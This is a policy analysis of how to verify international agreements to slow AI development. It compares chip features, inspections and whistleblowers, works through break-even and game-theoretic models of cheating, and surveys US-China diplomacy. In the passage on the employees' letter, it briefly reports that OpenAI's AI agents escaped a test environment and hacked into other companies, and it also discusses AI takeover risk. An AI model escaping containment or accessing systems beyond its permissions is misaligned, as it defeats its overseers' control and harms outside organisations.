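*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives critics a good argument by finding that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing security cameras to check that none leave, while on-chip location checks would first need better protection against tampering.

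Whether inspections are milder than on-chip checks depends on what a country wants to protect. Inspections put no foreign device inside a chip, so they suit a government that fears someone could shut down its chips. But they let foreigners into the building, whereas an on-chip check could reveal only the chip's general location.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification. One uses features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because these are less robust. The table adds inspections for comparison.

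| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness | Burden on the country checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Could start at once | Cannot easily show what chips compute | Foreigners enter sensitive sites |
| Satellite images | Need no consent | Show buildings, not computations | Low |
| National intelligence | Possible without the other side's help | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Espionage |
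| Whistleblower programmes | Relatively simple and ready to use | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are | Staff may reveal unrelated secrets |
| Interviews with staff | Relatively simple, with precedents | Depend on whether staff can lie undetected | Pressure on employees; lie detectors are open to abuse |
| Attached devices | Can fit some existing chips | Unsolved technical problems | Equipment inside data centres |
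| Features inside chips | Could give the most detailed evidence | Severe security problems; some chips may need replacing | Possible backdoors or shutdown |

None of the six layers is yet reliable enough to make the others redundant. Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, which a critic might take to mean that whistleblowers and spies make hardware unnecessary. But Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three human methods unclear, and they do not expect the hardware methods to be hard to evade until research has advanced considerably.

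The necessity test does change how much credit hardware deserves. Suppose that inspections would catch 50% of violations, whistleblowers 40% and intelligence agencies 30%. If the three work independently, the chance that all of them miss a violation is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

so together they catch 79%. Adding hardware that would catch half of all violations by itself raises this to 89.5%. The hardware contributes about 10 percentage points, not 50, and its cost should be set against that smaller gain. Its contribution would be greater if the human methods tended to fail together, as they might in a country that intimidates its engineers and also misleads inspectors.

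Inspectors and records of chip sales might be enough for a treaty that only limits how many chips each side owns, but not for one that regulates what the chips do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a compromise that slows the connections between groups of chips. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, which could carry text answers to users but not the data that chips exchange in large-scale training. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code, so the owner could keep its secrets, but it could no longer use its chips for large-scale training.

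Product liability is another alternative. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, would rather use it to discipline AI companies than require official approval. Liability requires no changes to chips and gives companies a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. It works best when victims can identify the company responsible and the company can afford to pay. A company could not compensate the victims of a global catastrophe, and a domestic liability law would give the United States no assurance about a secret Chinese project. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training may be of little use to a government that relies mainly on liability and will settle for less certainty.

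Hardware-based verification is sometimes less burdensome than the alternatives. Barnett expects that states that did not trust the monitoring might demand to see everything that ran on a rival's chips. As a last resort, they might have the chips switched off and let rival inspectors confirm it, which would end the income from running existing models. Baker and colleagues similarly compare hardware-based verification with US export controls, which block both harmless and military uses of chips in whole countries.

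### The break-even calculation

The balance test compares a certain cost with an uncertain benefit. If a scheme costs *C*, the disaster would cause a loss of *L*, and the scheme removes a share *r* of the risk, the benefit equals the cost when the probability of the disaster is

p = C / (L × r)

Suppose verification costs $20 billion and removes a fifth of the risk of a disaster that would cost $50 trillion, a little under half of the world's annual output. Verification then breaks even if the disaster's probability is 0.2%. If verification removes only 1% of the risk, the break-even probability is 4%. These values are illustrative, and industry groups would say that lost sales could push the cost of verification much higher.

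| Loss from the disaster | Removes 20% of the risk | Removes 5% | Removes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | 2% | 8% | 40% |
| $50 trillion | 0.2% | 0.8% | 4% |
| $500 trillion | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.4% |

Doubling the share of the risk that verification removes would increase its expected benefit as much as doubling the loss from a disaster, so a dispute about how well verification works can matter as much as one about how bad the disaster would be. Two officials who agree about the danger could still disagree about whether the burden is justified if one thinks verification would remove 20% of the risk and the other thinks 1%.

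The earlier example with inspectors, whistleblowers and spies shows that the answer depends on what other methods already catch. Suppose again that the rule covers half of the risk and that half of the responses succeed. Hardware that catches half of all violations removes 12.5% of the risk if it is the only method, and the break-even probability is about 0.3%. If the hardware adds only 10.5 percentage points to the share of violations that the human methods catch, it removes 2.6% of the risk, and the break-even probability rises to 1.5%.

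### How far estimates of the risk differ

Even Petrie and colleagues, who support verification, wrote in April 2025 that the risks flexHEG might address were all "presently various degrees of speculative". They saw this as a reason to build a device whose rules could change once people knew which risks were real.

Paul Christiano took a much more alarming view in November 2026. He helped to invent the method of training AI models on human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and controlling what happens on Earth, with people no longer able to stop them. In *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), he adds that recent events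 are roughly what one might expect shortly before "something really bad".

Speaking as a private citizen on a podcast a few days later, Christiano described the chance of an AI takeover over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also estimated a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI capable of overthrowing the government would exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

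Expert forecasters are far less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports estimates from the institute's panel of AI experts, surveyed in May and June. In September, the institute also asked four leading AI models for the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, a question similar to one the experts answered.

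| Deadline | Expert panel | Median of four AI models |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| End of 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| End of 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

Christiano's figure is not directly comparable because a takeover might not kill a tenth of humanity, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. The AI models' estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

If verification removes a fifth of the risk, the break-even point is 0.2%, and even the panel's estimate for 2030 is above that. If it removes 1%, the break-even point rises to 4%, which is above the panel's estimate of 2% for 2050 but below the AI models' 6%. The panel's and the AI models' estimates for 2050 differ by a factor of three, much less than the factor of 20 between the two assumptions about effectiveness.

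An estimate of $50 trillion may also be far too low for the loss from a catastrophe on this scale. A tenth of the world's population is about 830 million people. Valuing each life at $1 million, well below the figure US regulators normally use, would put the loss at $830 trillion. The break-even probability would then be about 0.24%, even if verification removed only 1% of the risk.

The lower estimates may be too low, because forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated it most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Those forecasts were about AI's capabilities, not its dangers, but the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise suggests the two are modestly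 connected. Assuming faster progress over the next six months raised the AI models' estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. Raising the panel's estimate by that much would still leave it far below Christiano's.

*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% found it too slow. The poll is weak evidence of support for monitoring chips, because someone worried about jobs or data centres' electricity use could give the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

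Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the fear has gone too far. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in September in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The argument resumed in November after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a possible US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put outside evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI.

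Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. In VandeHei and Allen (2026), *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he argues that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small, customised models that businesses use. This objection is about who bears the burden and does not depend on how dangerous AI is. A $2 million audit would add 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion model but would cost 20 times as much as a $100,000 model.

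Like Amodei's plan, which does not depend on special chips, hardware verification would have fixed costs. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would exempt nearly all small businesses. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify. Exempting these models would reduce the burden of verification but leave more of the risk uncovered.

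The timing of the risk matters as well as its probability. By Ansari's estimate, new features inside chips would not be in wide use before late 2031, too late to prevent a catastrophe by 2030. If the panel is right, most of the risk up to 2050 comes after 2030, so the features could still be worthwhile. The danger is much greater if Christiano is right about the next three years, but the chips would arrive too late. His warning is therefore a better argument for methods that could start now, such as inspections. Christiano's priority is for AI companies to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft, which would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve.

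### Burdens that money leaves out

The break-even formula does not count the loss of sovereignty or liberty. One way to include them is to ask how large these losses would have to be to cancel the benefit. If *X* is their value in money, verification is worthwhile as long as

X < pLr − C

If the risk is 2%, the loss is $50 trillion and verification removes a fifth of the risk, the right-hand side is $180 billion. A government would reject the scheme only if it considered the intrusion worse than losing that much. If verification removes only 1% of the risk, the result is minus $10 billion, so the scheme fails even if the intrusion is ignored.

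Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a restriction must leave the essence of a right intact, however great the benefit. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications violated the essence of the right to privacy. A verification scheme that involved reading everyone's conversations with AI would face this objection even if its benefits outweighed the burden.

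The formula also adds up burdens and benefits across the world, so it doesn't show how countries share them. A country with no frontier AI company might have to accept monitoring to control a danger that American and Chinese companies created. It would gain from preventing a global catastrophe, but it could reasonably ask the United States and China to bear more of the burden.

Verification could even create a danger of its own, because governments could abuse it. If it adds a probability *q* of abuse that causes a loss of *M*, the break-even probability becomes

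p = (C + qM) / (L × r)

Suppose that global monitoring adds a 0.1% chance of lasting political repression, and that people consider this as bad as losing $50 trillion. The expected harm is then $50 billion, more than twice the cost of the scheme. Including this harm raises the break-even probability from 0.2% to 0.7% if verification removes a fifth of the risk, and from 4% to 14% if it removes 1%. Someone who fears governments more than AI can therefore reject verification without getting the arithmetic wrong.

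### Preparing now to keep the choice open

Barnett's reply does not require governments to agree on the risk today. They may later decide that they must restrain AI, but by then it may no longer be possible, and nobody can identify the "point of no return" in advance. Barnett therefore recommends relatively cheap preparations that keep the choice open, much as a buyer might pay a small deposit to reserve a house.

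Preparation that costs *A* is worthwhile if

A < q × g × V

where *q* is now the chance that governments later want to restrain AI, *g* is how much preparation raises the chance that they succeed, and *V* is the value of succeeding. If preparation costs $1 billion, there is a 5% chance that governments will want restraint, preparation improves their chance of success by 10 percentage points, and success is worth $1 trillion, the expected benefit is $5 billion. A government can think that restraint will probably never be necessary and still find the preparation worth paying for.

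The reply is weakened because much of what could end the chance for restraint has little to do with hardware. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder and rates five as almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new approaches to AI that need less computing, the creation of dangerous models, the release of dangerous models, and the release of models that can run without people. Better chip tracking would not undo any of these. It would help more against the spread of untracked chips, which Barnett rates as difficult to reverse. A government could therefore pay for hardware-based verification and still lose the option of restraining AI later.

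Some of Barnett's proposed preparations would also be burdensome. Research on monitoring and compulsory reports from AI companies would not cost much, but Barnett also suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and steering them towards cloud services, which would make small companies and poorer countries more dependent on foreign suppliers. Barnett also wants new chips to have an always-on enforcement mechanism that requires a chip to prove where it is "in order to function". An importing country would have to accept now that its chips could be shut down, to preserve an option that other governments might use later.

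Barnett's design supports the fear that governments will use such tools once they exist, as do the US plans to consider stronger mechanisms, including operating licences, after location checks. Older monitoring systems have also gained new uses. The EU launched its Eurodac fingerprint database in 2003 to work out which country should handle an asylum claim, and since 2015 police have been able to search it when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes.

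The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a more encouraging precedent. It opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. Its members built most of the monitoring network anyway. The network has detected North Korea's nuclear tests, and its data now also help countries issue tsunami warnings. Building the network before the treaty took effect kept verification available for three decades without giving anyone control over another country's equipment. But the stations detect explosions from a distance, whereas AI verification would put devices inside or beside the computers that people use.

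The possibility of misuse belongs in the calculation too. If preparation creates a chance *h* that a government will misuse the tools, causing a loss of *H*, it is worthwhile only if

A + hH < q × g × V

In the example above, a 10% chance of misuse that costs $50 billion adds $5 billion to the left-hand side, bringing the total to $6 billion, more than the $5 billion benefit. Barnett's case for caution also applies here, because nobody can predict when a monitoring system will become too useful for the authorities to give up.

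Governments can reduce this danger by developing the tools without installing them. Baker and colleagues recommend research funding, pilot programmes and tests in which experts try to defeat the devices. If governments later decided to require verification, new chips would take years to reach enough data centres, but attached devices and inspectors could be in place much sooner. Developing network taps and training inspectors would therefore preserve much of the choice that Barnett wants to protect, without first putting an off switch in every chip.

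## Is international coordination needed, and would it hold?

Paying to keep restraint possible makes sense only if governments might one day choose it. Some officials and researchers think countries can manage AI without an international agreement, and others think any agreement would collapse. A government that holds either view has little use for a verified treaty, however private or secure the verification devices are.

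### The argument for coordination

The argument has three premises:

1. The harm crosses borders. If a company in one country lost control of an AI system, or its AI helped someone to build a biological weapon, people everywhere could suffer.
2. One-sided restraint exposes the state that practises it. A country that slows down alone may lose its lead, and its rival's AI will still be dangerous.
3. Restraint by both sides needs proof. Each government could gain by secretly carrying on while the other stopped, so neither can rely on a promise.

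If all three premises hold, governments need both an agreement and a way to check it. Verification matters only for the third premise, so someone who rejects either of the first two has no reason to discuss chips.

The premises also apply to fewer cases than they may seem to. Fraud, biased decisions and lost jobs fall mostly within one country, whose own laws can deal with them. Rivals can also make some agreements, such as setting up a hotline, without inspecting each other's data centres, because each would keep them anyway. The case for verification concerns restraints that a government would be tempted to break, such as a limit on training.

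### Would domestic rules be enough?

Only a few companies build the most capable models, and the leading ones are American. The United States could therefore make much of frontier AI safer by regulating its own companies, without negotiating with other countries. It could also use some of its lead time for safety research.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, puts illustrative numbers on this idea by modelling a leading country that is six months ahead of a follower. If both race at full speed, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone stops improving its AI for 12 months and keeps working on safety, the chance falls to 29%. If both countries pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%. On these figures, a country with a clear lead could get nearly all the benefit of a joint one-year pause by pausing alone.

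The leader could not pause alone for longer than 12 months, because the follower would have caught up by then. A joint pause can last longer, and it reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. All these results assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the model's final level of AI, which surpasses human scientists in every field. If the other country also goes on to reach that level, the chance of catastrophe is 94% with the leader's one-year pause and 79% even with a joint pause of 24 months.

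Some domestic rules raise the global chance of a catastrophe in Gan's model. Under a ceiling on monthly risk, the leader slows down most near the end, when its AI is most capable. The follower then catches up, and two very dangerous programmes run at once. The ceiling lowers the chance of a catastrophe from the leader's own AI, considered alone, from 75% to 65%, but raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. A rule that fixes the shares of computing for research and safety throughout lowers the global chance to 41%. The value of a domestic rule therefore depends on its design and on what the rival does.

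Some lawmakers who wrote domestic rules doubt that those rules are enough. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws argued that coordinated efforts to pace frontier AI are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They addressed the letter to AI companies, so it is better evidence for coordination among companies than for a treaty between countries.

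### Is it safer to stay ahead?

Some opponents of an international agreement accept that AI is dangerous but argue that the United States should stay ahead in developing it. They believe a lead gives the more careful country time to make its systems safe, and that an agreement might waste that lead. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has supported pacing AI development but also worries about authoritarian governments building stronger models than American ones.

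The leading side would not necessarily lose its lead in a joint pause, because the gap stays the same if both sides stop. The greater danger is that one side only pretends to stop.

Measures that protect a lead could even help an agreement, because they would give the leader more time to respond if the follower cheated. In Gan's model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has paused. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader, perhaps through better security at AI companies, extends that to 14.9 months. Cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter, roughly what chip export controls aim to do, extends it to 13.5 months.

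Before the US and Chinese leaders met in September 2026, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators suspected Washington of seeking AI talks because it feared losing its advantage. They expected more US export controls and thought these would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If the controls eventually led to China having as much computing power as the United States, a Chinese follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months.

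### Would rivals cheat?

States have cheated on arms control. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Soviet leaders admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout. It could protest for years without much risk because the radar took years to build and did little for Soviet defences while unfinished.

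A treaty can therefore survive some cheating if the other side has time to respond. This is less reassuring for AI, because a secret project might need only months to produce a decisive advantage. The two models discussed below cover how much time there would be and how tempting it would be to cheat.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

The US government rejects global control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over the technology. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump also opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

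China favours international rules on AI, preferably made through the United Nations. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. In September 2026 foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). But Beijing has not endorsed slowing AI development. The day before those remarks, reporters asked Guo about American executives' calls for a slowdown, and he warned that "fear-mongering" and confrontation would disrupt global governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026).

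The two governments have made more progress with each other than these positions suggest. After Trump visited China in May 2026, its foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). In September the governments formally set up a dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House uses the Trump administration's name for AI, "Super Intelligence".

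In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reported the speech, adds that Trump had agreed to the incident channel in September but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements a week later still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

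In Shenzhen, Chinese President Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Trump called for closer cooperation on "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy. The Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) does not mention verification. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. Bessent later said both leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

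Amodei had said that he opposed a one-sided American pause but that everyone should act if a global, verifiable pause that included China became possible. On 8 December a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China would agree to such a measure (直新闻, *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？*, 2026). The spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not answer yes or no. She said that China supported in-depth exchanges and practical cooperation on AI safety at the UN and elsewhere, and called for timely measures to prevent a loss of control (张, *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？*, 2026).

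So far, the United States and China have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to follow a principle about military decisions. These steps require little restraint and no inspections. The Trump administration has proposed checking the location of exported American chips, and Beijing has treated the possibility of such checks as a security threat. It is unclear from these positions whether either government would accept checks that applied equally to both.

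### The employees' letter

Many people who build frontier AI want governments to prepare for more than this. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. By 2 August, the statement had 1,324 signatories.

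A letter from AI leaders asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately slowing AI development across the whole frontier, though it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories fear that AI systems will start to improve their successors faster than people can understand or control them. They write that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and that the world lacks the tools to slow it collectively (Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).

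Two events that summer help explain the timing. In June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI supported the letter. It wrote in a statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world may at some point need to slow frontier development, and that the company hoped to help develop the tools for this in work led by the US government.

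The letter is strong evidence that competing companies see the same obstacle to acting alone. It is weaker evidence of support for specifically hardware-based verification, because "technical tools" could also mean inspections, tests of finished models or better records. The employees who signed may also be more worried than their colleagues. They give up little by calling for such tools, whereas a government that adopts them must accept checks on its own data centres.

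### When cheating does not pay

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when a state would keep to an agreement on AI. Two equally matched powers have accepted limits. Either can defect by breaking them in secret. When the other finds out, it abandons the limits as well, and a race begins. The model needs three numbers:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race. Aarne and Petrie set the value of continued cooperation at 1, so a U(W) of 2 means that winning is worth twice as much.
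- P is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- Q is the chance that the first state to defect wins the race, provided that there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. A defector therefore gains only if the race avoids catastrophe, which has a probability of 1 − P, and if it then wins, which has a probability of Q. Defecting is worth U(W) × (1 − P) × Q on average, while complying is worth 1. Cooperation holds if

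U(W) × (1 − P) × Q < 1

Verification works by lowering Q. If the other side discovers the violation almost at once, both sides start the race nearly level and Q is close to 0.5. If the defector has a year's head start, Q could be much higher.

Aarne and Petrie consider a U(W) of at most 1.5 and a P of at least 10% reasonable. At those limits, cooperation holds if Q is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74. A state would therefore need odds of about 3 to 1 in its favour before defecting made sense, and they think flexHEG devices could plausibly expose a violation before it reached those odds. If U(W) is 2, however, Q must be below 0.56, only slightly above an even chance. The table shows the highest value of Q at which cooperation holds.

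| Value of winning | P = 1% | P = 10% | P = 30% | P = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.95 | Any |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.71 | Any |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

In the bottom row, the first three limits are below 0.5. A state with those beliefs would accept an even chance of winning, so even immediate detection would not deter it.

If the risk is high enough, cooperation holds whatever Q is. To find that level, suppose that the defector is certain to win, so that Q is 1. The condition becomes U(W) × (1 − P) < 1, which is true when

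P > 1 − 1/U(W)

Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U(W), which is correct only when U(W) is exactly 2. The true threshold is 33%, not 67%, when winning is worth 1.5, and 75%, not 25%, when winning is worth 4. The second error is more dangerous because it makes an unstable agreement look safe. For example, if U(W) is 4 and P is 30%, a defector with an even chance of winning would expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 1.4, and would do better to cheat. The mistake does not affect the 0.74 example, which uses the correct condition.

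The encouraging result depends heavily on the value of winning, U(W). Aarne and Petrie note that a state valuing territory and resources in proportion to their size might set U(W) from 2 to 10. With P at 10%, verification cannot make cooperation hold once U(W) passes about 2.2, unless it can push the defector's chance of winning below one half. A leader who talks about AI mainly as a contest for supremacy may well set U(W) above 2.2.

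The model also assumes that defeat by a rival is no better than a global catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in their main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68, because a failed attempt to win would be less bad.

A similar calculation applies to deciding whether to join an agreement. Suppose one country is so far ahead that it has an 80% chance of winning. With a U(W) of 1.5 and a P of 10%, racing is worth 1.08 to it and cooperating is worth 1, so it would refuse to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the country behind could then offer concessions. In this example, the concessions would have to make cooperation at least 8% more valuable to the leader.

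They also compare agreements that only verify compliance with agreements in which the chips enforce the rules. Under verification alone, both sides keep unrestricted computing power and can respond quickly, which keeps Q near 0.5. If the agreement collapsed, though, both could immediately use that power for forbidden work, and the race could be especially dangerous. Enforcement prevents most violations, but it could be more tempting to break than verification, because a state that got around it would have a large advantage while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

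### How long a pause could last

Aarne and Petrie's model does not account for the passage of time. Gan's model does, and it shows how an agreement that holds at first can fail later even if neither side cheats. Gan's model was prompted by a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China pause frontier AI from 2035 to 2040.

In a simplified version, the follower's speed is

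a + δG

where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap between the two countries and *δ* is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader stops when the gap is *G*<sub>0</sub>, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG<sub>0</sub>/a)

months. Suppose that learning from the leader accounts for about four-fifths of the follower's speed at first. When it has closed half the gap, it has only half as much left to learn, and its speed falls to about 60% of what it was. Near the end it relies almost entirely on its own research and moves at about 20% of its original speed. This is why it needs 12 months to close a six-month lead. The 12 months is not a discovery, however. Gan takes it from the AI Futures Project's judgment and chooses the rate of learning to match.

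While both countries comply with a pause, neither's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause has the same gap to close but twice the research capacity, so it would catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12. After two years of pause, it would need 5.7 months. The leader has to detect the violation and respond before the follower catches up.

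Gan then asks whether governments would pay for enough monitoring. The table gives each outcome's value to the country choosing the row.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, advancing is better whatever the rival does, so both advance and get 1.0. With monitoring, a cheat who is not discovered in time gets 3.2, but if the rival finds out and restarts its own programme, the cheat gets only 1.0. Let *m* be the monthly rate at which monitoring exposes a continuing violation and *w* the time available to respond. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

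m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

At the start, when *w* is 12 months, *m* must be about 0.032. This gives only a 32% chance of exposing the follower in time, but the follower would lose enough if it failed that it is still deterred.

Monitoring imposes a loss of 27 × *m* on each country, in the same units. Neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so *m* cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Together, the two limits mean that an agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9.

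| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed | Most that either side will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The limit moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5 if the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify it, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable. Alternatively, halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to month 31.8. Monitoring still works at that point, but the model stops applying because Gan's example assumes a 36-month pause, which would then end before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start. A one-month delay in responding brings the original limit forward to month 14.8.

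These dates are illustrations, not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Several assumptions matter:

- Gan chose the values in the table of outcomes and the cost of monitoring, and did not estimate them from evidence.
- Monitoring never gives false alarms, and both countries accept what it finds.
- A follower that overtakes the paused leader wins a decisive advantage. In the same example, a leader that waits for the full 36 months before restarting still reaches the final level of AI first, so this may exaggerate the danger.
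- The leader's own chance to cheat stays the same throughout the pause. If it also grows with compute, the limit could fall from 18.9 months to 12.4.
- Monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets. Gan leaves out the security cost of transparency, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason that arms control is rare.

The last omission makes the limits too generous. If the harm to each country from giving away secrets equals a third of the cost of monitoring, the total cost rises from 27 to 36 for each unit of monitoring, the necessary response time rises to 9.2 months, and cooperation fails at around month 10. This favors devices that reveal as little as possible, since better privacy would extend the agreement just as cheaper monitoring would.

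Deterrence may also be too low a standard. At the start of Gan's pause, a follower that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of going undetected until it was too late. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching it in time would need a monitoring level of about 0.19, more than three times the level either side would accept.

Gan assumes that a treaty does not control the growth of compute, but it could. If both countries also stopped adding chips, the follower's catch-up time would no longer shrink. But inspectors would then have to verify the number of chips as well as their use, and both economies would have less computing power for ordinary purposes.

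### How disagreement over risk becomes refusal to verify

In both models, a government's estimate of the risk affects how much verification it would need and how much it would accept. Suppose two governments each value winning at 2. One puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 30% and will keep to an agreement as long as a defector's chance of winning is below 0.71. The other puts it at 1% and will keep to the agreement only if that chance is below 0.51. Verification has to be good enough to deter the government that is more sceptical of the risk, which therefore needs the closest watching but sees the least reason to accept it.

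Suppose one government in Gan's model thinks every chance of catastrophe in the main example is a fifth as large. Racing looks less dangerous to it, so its gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to about 0.8, and it will pay for only about half as much monitoring. Cheating also looks more attractive. An agreement would now need a response time of 33 months, but only 12 are available, so it would fail on the first day, even if the other government were as worried as before.

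A higher risk of catastrophe does not always help cooperation. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the main scenario, the leader at first cannot credibly threaten to respond to cheating, because it would rather let the follower go ahead than restart a race with an 80% chance of catastrophe. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1, or about three days.

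Even a government that does not fear runaway AI may want an agreement to stop the AI race if it expects to lose. But its rival, which expects to win, would have less reason to agree, and the two governments would still value verification very differently.

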